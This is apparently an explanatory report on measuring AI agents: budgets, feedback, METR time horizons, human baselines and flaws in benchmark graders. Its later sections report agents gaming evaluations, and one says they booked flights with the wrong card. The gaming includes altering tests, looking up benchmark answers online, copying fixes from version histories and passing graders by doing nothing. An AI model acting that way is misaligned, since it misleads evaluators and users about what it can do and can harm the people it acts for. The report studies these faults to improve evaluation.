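When an agent can submit repeatedly within one attempt, it also matters whether the agent can recognize a correct answer itself or has to be told. In the Security Institute's feedback condition, the software showed the agent whether each submission was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. In the other condition, the agent learned only that its answer had been saved. In both conditions, a prompt invited the agent to improve its answer or try another approach.

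On HLE, repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 points without it. HLE agents had no tools, so feedback was their only outside check on an answer. On SWE-bench Pro, repeated submissions added 16 points with feedback and 13 without it. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically clear effect on whether the agent eventually succeeded.

If an agent is told whether each answer is correct and can try again, its exam score partly measures guessing. The researchers removed HLE's multiple-choice questions because an agent could have tried every option. Someone who asks a model an exam-style question at work rarely has an answer key to check the response against. Such feedback is more realistic for a programmer with a good set of tests or a hacker looking for a flag.

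The results without feedback are closer to ordinary use, but they still count a correct answer that the agent later abandons. A user who receives only one final answer would therefore see less than the 9-point gain on HLE.

### Limits applied afterwards and limits enforced during the run

Running a benchmark separately at every budget is expensive, so researchers often run it once with a large budget and then apply lower limits to the finished attempts. They count a success at a lower limit only if the agent reached it within that limit. McFadyen and colleagues built their success curves this way.

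The method works if the agent would have behaved the same way up to the cut-off on a smaller budget. This is plausible when the agent doesn't know its budget, as in the tests by Kassianik and colleagues. They ran agents on Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges, and on BOTS v1, in which the agent uses a company's security logs to investigate attacks. They recalculated the scores as if each attempt had stopped at $0.80. The table shows four of the Cybench results.

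| Model | Score with $0.80 limit (%) | Score for the full attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 | 94.0 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1 | 86.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9 | 43.9 |

The order is the same, but the gap between DeepSeek v4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 shrinks from 20 points to 12. DeepSeek v4 Pro shows no gain from the larger budget because its runs were actually capped at $0.75. Applying limits after a run can only show the effect of a smaller budget than the one the model had.

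Researchers have to rerun an agent to learn what a larger budget would do. Kassianik and colleagues did this once, for DeepSeek v4 Flash on BOTS v1. The score rose from 73.0% to 73.9% when they doubled the cap from $2.10 to $4.20, with a 95% interval for the change from −4.9 to +6.9 points. A separate limit of 250 messages stopped 8 of 93 attempts at the lower cap and 14 at the higher one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the spending cap.

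When an agent fails after using its whole budget, that doesn't show it would have succeeded with more. In the joint exercise, one model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but Seah and colleagues found that raising its limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens barely changed its success rate. They concluded that it had been using the tokens unproductively.

Li and colleagues found that a larger budget did help. With a limit of 115,000 output tokens, their local model passed only 1 of 48 attempts to build a converter model, and in 26 of them it submitted the empty template unchanged. With 230,000 tokens, it passed 32 of 62. A larger budget helped only one of the two agents, although both ran out of tokens often enough to suggest that they needed one.

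An agent that knows its limit may plan differently, so applying a limit after the run could misestimate its score under that limit. Li and colleagues tested part of this by telling the agent it had 115,000 tokens while allowing it 230,000. It passed all four attempts, compared with one of eight on the same tasks when the limit was in fact 115,000. In this small test, the enforced limit affected the results much more than the stated one.

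That may be because the agent could not see how many tokens it had used. When the researchers added a running count to the tool results, the share of attempts cut off at the limit fell from 10 of 24 to 2 of 16. The success rate rose from 14 of 24 to 12 of 16, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Other research suggests that agents manage budgets poorly. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to predict how much more budget they would need to finish a task, and found that stronger agents were not necessarily better at it (a correlation of about 0.35). Stopping early when success looked unlikely saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed attempts.

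*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) cites an experiment in which allowing a search agent more tool calls did not by itself improve its results. Showing large models how many calls they had in total and how many remained could help them use the calls better, when they also had steps for planning and checking. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to turn their model's abilities into a cheap program. Some agents that ran out of tokens did much better when the researchers let them continue, but most of the programs still performed worse than the model itself.

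When limits are enforced, a score can fall as the budget grows, which a cumulative success curve cannot show. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) gave ten models 4, 10 or 20 minutes to build predictive models for four data-science competitions. The typical score held steady or improved with each increase in time in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and competition, and fell at least once in the other 17. If time made no difference, only about one in six combinations would avoid a fall by chance, so the longer limits probably did help overall.

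The agents also received different instructions at each time limit, so time alone may not explain the differences in score. The scores cover only successful attempts, and an agent that overran its limit counted as a failure even if it had already produced a valid file.

*AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect from a longer enforced time limit. Agents had to write a new training task that another model would solve on some attempts but not too many. With 45 minutes, none of the five agents scored above 0.20 out of 1. When the researchers gave one of them, Kimi K3, 180 minutes, its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541.

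Most of the tasks that agents wrote in 45 minutes were too easy or too hard. An agent could only discover this by running the target model on a draft, and the three-hour limit left more time to do that and adjust the draft. Applying a 45-minute limit to the three-hour runs afterwards might have given a score even lower than 0.184, because an agent that knows it has three hours has little reason to finish that early.

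Each usable task took about four hours of running time and cost $12 to $13 under either limit, so the extra time did not make Kimi K3 more efficient. Those figures imply that about 19% of the short runs and 60% of the long runs produced a usable task. If the chance were the same for every task, four short runs would produce at least one usable result about 57% of the time (1 − 0.81⁴), or about as often as one long run. Someone would still have to test the four results and keep a good one.

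## Comparing agents with people by hours worked

People also get further when they have more time, so whether an agent beats an expert can depend on how many hours each gets. The best-known example is RE-Bench, which Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR released in November 2024.

### RE-Bench and its 32 hours

RE-Bench has seven research-engineering tasks in machine learning, such as writing fast code for a graphics processor. A program scores each solution on a continuous scale rather than as pass or fail. With a two-hour budget, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts, according to Stanford HAI, an AI institute. The experts overtook the agents as the budget grew, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents.

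These ratios depend on which solution counts as zero. Scores of 0.4 and 0.1 differ by a factor of four, but adding one point to every score would make them 1.4 and 1.1, a ratio of about 1.3. The change in who scores higher is more informative because adding a constant to every score wouldn't affect it.

The 32 hours were a total over several shorter runs, and only the best run counted. Each human run lasted about eight hours, so the experts' figure is roughly the best of four runs. Suppose that experts average 0.6 after eight hours, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that their scores follow a bell curve. The best of four runs will average about 0.91, even though nobody worked for longer than eight hours. Suppose that an agent also averages 0.6, in two-hour runs, but with a standard deviation of only 0.1. The best of its 16 runs will average about 0.78, which is lower than the experts'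 figure because the agent's scores vary less.

The 32-hour result is therefore good evidence that the best of a few experts could beat the best of many agent runs. It is weaker evidence of how an expert or an agent would do with 32 uninterrupted hours. PaperBench tested this more directly by letting people continue the same attempt for up to 48 hours.

The result is also two years old. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR has tested on its coding and optimization tasks.

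### How to calculate a time horizon

In RE-Bench, people and agents had the same number of hours. METR's time horizon instead uses human hours to measure how hard a task is. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks: the seven from RE-Bench, 66 that take a person less than a minute, and 97 from HCAST, a METR collection with tasks of up to 30 hours. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A longer one, which took people 56 minutes, is to convert data from one format to another after working out the rules from examples.

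The researchers first timed skilled people on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another eight, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. The geometric mean suits completion times because they tend to be spread evenly by ratio, with about as many people taking twice the typical time as half of it.

Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers converted every result to a success or a failure. On RE-Bench, an agent succeeded if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

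Finally, they fitted a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is how long the task takes a human. The fit determines β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is 50%.

Suppose h is two hours, β is 0.6 and the logarithms are to base 2, so each doubling of task length counts as one step. A 30-minute task is two steps shorter than h, and the agent's chance of success is σ(1.2), or 77%. An eight-hour task is two steps longer, and the chance is 23%. The agent's chance is 80% on a task of about 24 minutes, so its 80% horizon is about a fifth of h. In Kwa and colleagues' data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

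METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent can work alone, though people often read a two-hour horizon that way. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Stringing together 1,000 one-hour maths problems also doesn't make a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them at the same time.

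An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From seconds to 27 hours

In the original data, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated that it had doubled every 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240 days). They trusted this trend more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction.

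By May 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the models' abilities. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite. Its November update introduced harder tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some take people far longer than the original ones and that others are more open-ended, including some that call for judgement, on which models did less well.

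On the new tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with 3.4-fold originally. Kwa and colleagues had projected that the horizon would pass a month of work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach that length around September 2027. This simple extrapolation assumes that the trend continues for tasks much longer than those in METR's earlier suite.

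A horizon depends on the scaffold and budget as much as any other agent score does. In METR's standard procedure, evaluators first choose a scaffold for the model, such as ReAct, Claude Code or Codex, on a small development set, and fix faults that cause spurious failures. They then run the agent six times on each task in a separate test set, with a token limit and a time limit for each run. Afterwards, they check whether the token limit was high enough.

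They also look for cheating. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, people flag others by hand, and several reviewers decide which ones to rescore. These decisions can change the horizon, since a model that cheats mostly on long tasks would have a longer horizon if its cheating counted as success.

### Errors in the human times

The formula treats each task's length as known, but METR estimates it from a few human attempts. In the 2025 study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and METR left the failures out of the calculation.

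Suppose five people try a task. Two finish, in three hours and five hours, and the other three give up after eight. The task's recorded length is √(3 × 5), or 3.9 hours, although most of the group needed more than eight. METR (2026), in a January note on the measure's limitations, accepted that counting the failures would increase the recorded lengths. It had left them out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. That is a fair reason not to count every failure as evidence of difficulty, but some of those people presumably failed because the task was hard.

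In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, independent analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated how much this matters. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The analysis also estimated that if METR's human times were all too long or too short by about as much as one tester typically differs from another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 10-hour horizon could then become about 4 hours or 23 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because a constant error cancels out.

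Errors that differ between short and long tasks are more serious. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility the public data cannot rule out. If those people worked twice as fast as the ones who did the easy tasks, an apparent rise in the horizon from 1 hour to 16 hours would really be a rise from 1 hour to 32. The horizon would then have doubled five times instead of four in the same period, so it would have grown faster than the chart shows.

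Kwa and colleagues may have run into this kind of error when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified. Annotators had estimated how long each repair would take an engineer who had spent a few hours learning the code. With those estimates, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the estimates may be too low, particularly for the easier repairs, which would make growth look faster than it was.

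METR also has no usable human times for many of its tasks. In the original suite, researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that experts estimated the times for 29% of the 228 tasks in the 2026 version, or about 66 tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 96 tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench with measured times. If all the estimates are for tasks from those two collections, as they were in 2025, about 41% of the tasks there have no measured time. Cotra adds that the longest tasks, which matter most for the latest models, are the most likely to have a guessed time.

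### Whose hours?

METR timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who had about five years of experience on average but were new to the code they were working on. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. A repair that takes a contractor ten hours might take a maintainer between 33 minutes and two hours. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

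METR therefore recommends reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer, so the time horizon is a poor guide to how much of an experienced employee's day an agent could take over. METR has also said that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its testers.

Ignoring failed attempts makes the times too short even for METR's own testers, while the testers' unfamiliarity with the code makes the times too long for someone who already knows it. These problems don't cancel out, because the first is a measurement error and the second depends on whose work the agent might do.

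The choice of people matters in other fields too. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculates horizons for a collection of mathematical programming problems. It treats these horizons as summaries of that one benchmark, not as constants of the model, and says they depend on the human baseline and the type of task.

### Few long tasks and one flat stretch

For models with long horizons, a few tasks can largely determine the result. METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) acknowledged that none of the tasks took more than 30 hours and that the choice of tasks often leaves a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. For instance, if most of the very long tasks are in cybersecurity, a model that is good at cybersecurity will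 have a long horizon.

The blog post *How to game the METR plot* argues that just 14 prompts dominated discussion of AI in 2025. It adds that the topic of each task is public, so a developer could train its models on those topics, even unintentionally. METR keeps about 85% of the tasks themselves private, which makes it hard to memorize solutions but does not stop a developer from training on similar problems.

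Horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. METR found that its curve is very sensitive to how often models fail on very easy tasks. A few such failures flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

An 80% horizon is also ambiguous. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* points out that it can refer to a task of typical difficulty for its length, which is roughly what METR calculates, or to a task picked at random. Suppose that one-hour tasks come in three equally common kinds, and that a model solves the typical kind 80% of the time, the easy kind 97% and the hard kind 31%. It then solves a random one-hour task only 69% of the time, because the hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones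 can raise it. The two meanings give the same horizon at 50%, but at 80% the second gives a shorter one. Someone who wants to know how often an agent will succeed on the next piece of work needs the second meaning.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, questioned a more basic assumption. METR's formula treats each doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty. They replaced it with

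log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

where α is the model's ability and f is a curve that all the models share. METR's method amounts to making f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend, subject to the condition that longer tasks never get easier on average, and fitted it to 228 tasks and 26 models.

The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a typical task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. The new curve also made better predictions for tasks held out of the fit.

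METR had tried flexible curves earlier and found no improvement. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because METR fitted a separate curve to each model, which left less data for each curve.

Their correction mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era, which have horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of those horizons move outside METR's 95% intervals, but the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, and the researchers do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their ability scores, once rescaled, almost exactly reproduce METR's horizons (R² = 0.996), so METR's chart may be a better record of general ability on these tasks than of the human time that models can match.

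The finding matters more for future time horizons, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily for tasks that take people days or weeks. Another flat stretch in that range would let a small improvement in models lengthen horizons sharply, while a steep one would make real progress look like stagnation. Outside software, human time can be a poor guide to difficulty for tasks of any length, as METR found with tasks that involve understanding videos.

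### What a fair human baseline requires

A comparison is easiest to interpret when people and agents face the same task under the same conditions. METR generally gives both the same instructions and tools, and the same program scores their work. Equal hours are harder to define, because an agent usually takes more steps per hour than a person. This favours the agent at the start of a contest with a fixed time limit, as on RE-Bench.

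People's results also depend on how motivated they are to finish. METR asks its testers to work as quickly as possible, but it has given little weight to how often they succeed because, it says, they had poor incentives to complete long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for using those success rates anyway. On the longer tasks in the 2025 study, people succeeded in 51% of attempts, so an agent that succeeds half the time may already match them. The post estimates that agents would reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027 if they were measured against people's actual reliability. That reliability is a reasonable standard for someone deciding whether to hire a similar contractor, but it is too low for judging whether an agent can do what a well-motivated expert could, because some of the people may have given up on tasks they could have finished.

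Human completion times depend on whether people could use AI, as PaperBench's participants could. If a better assistant halved the human time for every task, a four-hour horizon would become a two-hour one without any change in the agent. Times measured without AI give a fixed scale for tracking a trend, although they no longer describe how most programmers work.

Attempts by people and agents should also be selected in the same way, which they were not on PaperBench. METR times only the people who succeed but counts every run by the agent, so a task can have a length of four hours even if most people never finished it. A similar problem can arise when people choose which of their own tasks to report. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* left out METR's late-2025 study of 57 developers because, by METR's account, the developers had submitted tasks selectively and had not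 reported their times reliably.

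## Graders that run tests or check the final state

Success rates and time horizons depend on a grader to decide which attempts succeeded. For most software and web tasks, the grader is a program. Programs take few resources to run and usually grade the same attempt the same way each time, but they check only what their designers specified.

### What the programs check

A *unit test* runs part of the submitted code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. One of the library benchmark's tests might renew a loan on 31 January and check the due date. *Fuzz testing* instead runs the code on many random inputs and compares the results with those of a program known to be correct. *Answer matching* checks whether the agent's reply matches a stored answer or contains it. A *final-state check* examines what the agent changed. For example, after an agent handles a customer's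 request, the grader compares the company's database with a copy that shows the right outcome.

| Method | How it can pass bad work | How it can fail good work |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | No test tries the input that breaks the code | A test requires a detail that the task never mentioned |
| Answer matching | The reply lists every possible answer, or contains the right one after the word "not" | The reply gives the right answer in a different form |
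| Final-state check | The agent also changed something that the grader doesn't look at | Several outcomes are acceptable, but the stored copy shows only one |

A stricter check often wrongly passes fewer agents but wrongly fails more. Suppose a library asks an agent to renew one borrower's loan. A grader that checks only that loan would pass an agent that also deleted another borrower's record. Comparing the entire database would catch the deletion, but it might also fail an agent for adding a harmless note to the account.

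*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for a trustworthy result. *Outcome validity* means the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task. *Task validity* means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark claims to measure. If the library project's version history contains the repaired code, an agent can copy it and pass the tests with a working repair. Outcome validity holds because the repair works, but task validity fails because the agent didn't have to be able to find and fix the fault.

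### Ten benchmarks and an agent that does nothing

The same researchers turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers how benchmark developers report their results. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and ran experiments to confirm the faults they found. Seven failed on outcome validity, seven failed on task validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. For eight of them, the developers did not acknowledge weaknesses in the design.

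| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | 38% for an agent that does nothing |
| TAU-bench, retail tasks | The same | 6% for an agent that does nothing |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance software jobs) | Agents can alter the tests | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Random inputs vary too little | 31 points too high |
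| WebArena (tasks on websites) | The grader accepts some empty replies and ignores irrelevant extra text | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (computer use), Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

These figures measure different things. The 28 points on OSWorld are an error in one real agent's score, while the 100% on SWE-Lancer is the score an agent could get by cheating, though no agent had got it that way.

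TAU-bench (also written τ-bench) has 50 airline tasks, 19 of which are intentionally impossible. A customer might ask to change a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the rules and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns an empty reply also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes these tasks and scores 38%, higher than the 35% that Zhu and colleagues cite for an agent based on GPT-4o. The 35% is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks the GPT-4o agent passed, since it probably handled some requests that required a change, which an empty reply can't do. An agent that pasted the entire database into its reply could pass another 2% of the airline tasks by answer matching.

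The checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. One of its checks counted an attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the command had not run. This flaw alone had raised scores by 32.5 points. The researchers became suspicious of another check because agents always passed it in trial runs, and they found a shortcut that let agents pass without carrying out the attack.

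### Probing a grader without running a model

Many of these faults would show up if the designers graded a few submissions they had written themselves. Four kinds of submission are especially useful, and the library benchmark shows what each could reveal:

- **Empty:** the original program, without any changes, should fail.
- **Corrupted:** a working repair with one essential line missing should fail.
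- **Wrong but well-formed:** tidy code that handles 31 January and no other date should fail.
- **Correct but different:** a repair that makes the loan due on 1 March should pass, if the fault report allows that date.

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tried such probes on their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. An agent has to download trade records page by page, retry failed requests, remove duplicates, and submit the cleaned records with a short report on the work. An empty set of records with a tidy report scored 0.648 out of 1. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct records. Pairing the correct records with a report that contradicted them lowered the score by 0.398, which would put it below that of the empty submission.

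The grader checked things such as whether the number of records matched the number stated in the agent's own report, but it never compared the records with the true ones.

ComtradeBench had a second fault, which hid the first. Its scaffold handled retries, duplicates and pagination itself, so the model had almost nothing to decide. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script without any language model scored 96.8. Zhang and colleagues then changed the grader and the scaffold, separately and together. With the original scaffold, a grader that checked the records against the correct data still gave seven models identical scores, because the scaffold had submitted the same records for all of them. Scores differed only when that grader was used and the models had to do the work themselves. Eight models then ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B.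 The zeros may exaggerate the difference in judgement, since the models also had to write out the entire set of records, and a weak model could fail at that alone.

The researchers found different faults in other benchmarks. Switching between TAU-bench's four scaffolds moved one model's score by up to 0.267 and changed the ranking of models, although the official grader does compare the outcome with the correct one. That is compatible with the 38% score for doing nothing, because a grader that compares outcomes accurately can still pass an idle agent if the correct outcome is no change. One part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard checks whether a model's request to a tool matches the tool's specification, not whether the request works when the tool runs.

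Designers often test a grader by running it on a reference solution. A pass shows that the task is solvable, but it is weak evidence that the grader isn't too strict. On SWE-bench Verified, all the original human repairs pass, but the projects' developers wrote the tests to go with those repairs, so a different repair that works equally well may still fail.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

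OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such problems from an earlier benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting further gains.

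OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the faults they reported. The reviewers found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required one particular way of writing the fix. In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

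One narrow test fails any repair without a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description. One set of wide tests comes from a repair that fixed three faults. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described fault and still failed.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI selected, which were ones a strong model found hard. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If none of them could be solved from the description alone, the highest score a model could get without cheating would be about 84%, so the leading models may already have been close to that limit.

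For the same reason, the audit was unlikely to find lenient tests, which o3 would pass more often. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research on such tests, which found that agents had passed 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks with incorrect repairs, and that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training. When it used GPT-5 to question three models about the benchmark, each could reproduce the original fix or details of the task's wording for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and success on those tasks would add about 6 points to a score. In one of them, the tests require a setting that the task description does not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it took the setting from the project's later release notes, which it had seen in training. A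 model that has seen the answer can therefore pass an over-strict test that a good programmer could fail.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Of these, a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken, and a separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken. The faults included narrow tests, wide tests, misleading descriptions, and tests that let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers chose tests that passed incomplete repairs as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole benchmark, which judged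 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests.

The best published score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 200 of the 731 tasks are broken, solving every sound task would give a score of only 72.6%, so at least 7.7 points of the top score came from broken tasks. With the engineers' count of 249, the figure is at least 14 points. Lenient tests, lucky guesses and memorized fixes could all have contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

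These faults may also help explain why extra tokens barely raised scores on SWE-bench Pro in the Security Institute's experiment, because a larger token budget is unlikely to help an agent guess an unstated requirement.

### The same code before tests and before reviewers

A contributor to a software project submits a repair as a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers review it. Even if the repair passes the tests, they may ask for clearer code, documentation or new tests before they merge it.

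METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared whether an agent's code passed tests with whether it was ready to merge. The agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simple ReAct scaffold, attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects that had taken maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. It passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts (95% confidence interval ±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand. None was ready to merge, including the four that had passed every test.

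| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was associated with getting the core function right but had little connection with the other problems. METR estimated that the four submissions would need 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time a maintainer took to do the whole task. The estimate is rough because METR's staff made it, not the people who wrote the original code. Both projects also have stricter standards than most software.

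Four submissions are too few to estimate a rate reliably. Even if maintainers would accept 40% of such work, there would be a 13% chance (0.6⁴) that they would accept none of the four.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger study, in which four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written repairs for 95 tasks. The repairs came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that their projects had merged, and METR did not tell them which repairs came from people.

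The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs, although the projects had once accepted all of them. The difference measures how much such decisions vary. Reviewers may disagree, standards may have changed, and the maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally use. Their objections were mostly minor, and on average they judged the human repairs to be 90% of the way to being acceptable.

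METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so an acceptance rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. Across the five models, the adjusted scores averaged 24 points below the test scores, and about half of the repairs that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Maintainers rejected some repairs for poor style, but others because they broke something else in the program or did not fix the fault.

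The size of the gap is uncertain. The 68% rate comes from only 47 human repairs, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's published intervals leave out. If the true rate were 55% or 81%, the adjusted score in the example would be 62% or 42% instead of 50%. The adjustment also assumes that reviewers sometimes reject good work but never accept bad work by mistake.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every repair that failed the tests. It checked this on the 31 such repairs, which covered 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid repair. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but neither sample was random, and OpenAI deliberately chose difficult tasks. Even if good repairs failed on all of the 16% of tasks that OpenAI found faulty, and maintainers would accept a third to a half of those repairs, as they did for repairs that passed,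 the adjusted gap would shrink only from 24 points to between 12 and 16.

A stronger objection is that the agents had only one attempt. A human contributor can read the maintainers' comments and revise the code, and an agent might do the same if given them. METR agrees and says the study doesn't show a limit on what the models can do. It also expects better prompting would solve many of the quality problems. The results therefore measure how much unreviewed work is ready to use, which matters for claims about working without human help, but not how much an agent could finish with feedback.

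The choice of grader greatly affected time horizons too. On these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by the maintainers. Neither figure is precise, because most of the tasks are short and similar in length. The study gives little evidence about whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

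### Exploited graders and borrowed answers

A grader can also pass bad work when the agent cheats. METR (2026) defines cheating on its tasks as exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, instead of solving the task as intended. Some agents find the answer, for instance by looking up the benchmark online. Others alter the tests or extract hidden information about the grader.

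Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search HAL's trajectories from four of its nine benchmarks. They report that many agents took shortcuts, such as searching for a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. They also found harmful actions that a success rate would not reveal, including flight bookings with the wrong credit card. The search also led them to discover the test examples in TAU-bench's official scaffold, after they had paid for the runs.

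Cheating appears to be common on long tasks. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), agents cheated in at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. On its test suite, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. METR thinks the rate can depend on the scaffold's prompts and the task's wording as well as on the model's own tendencies.

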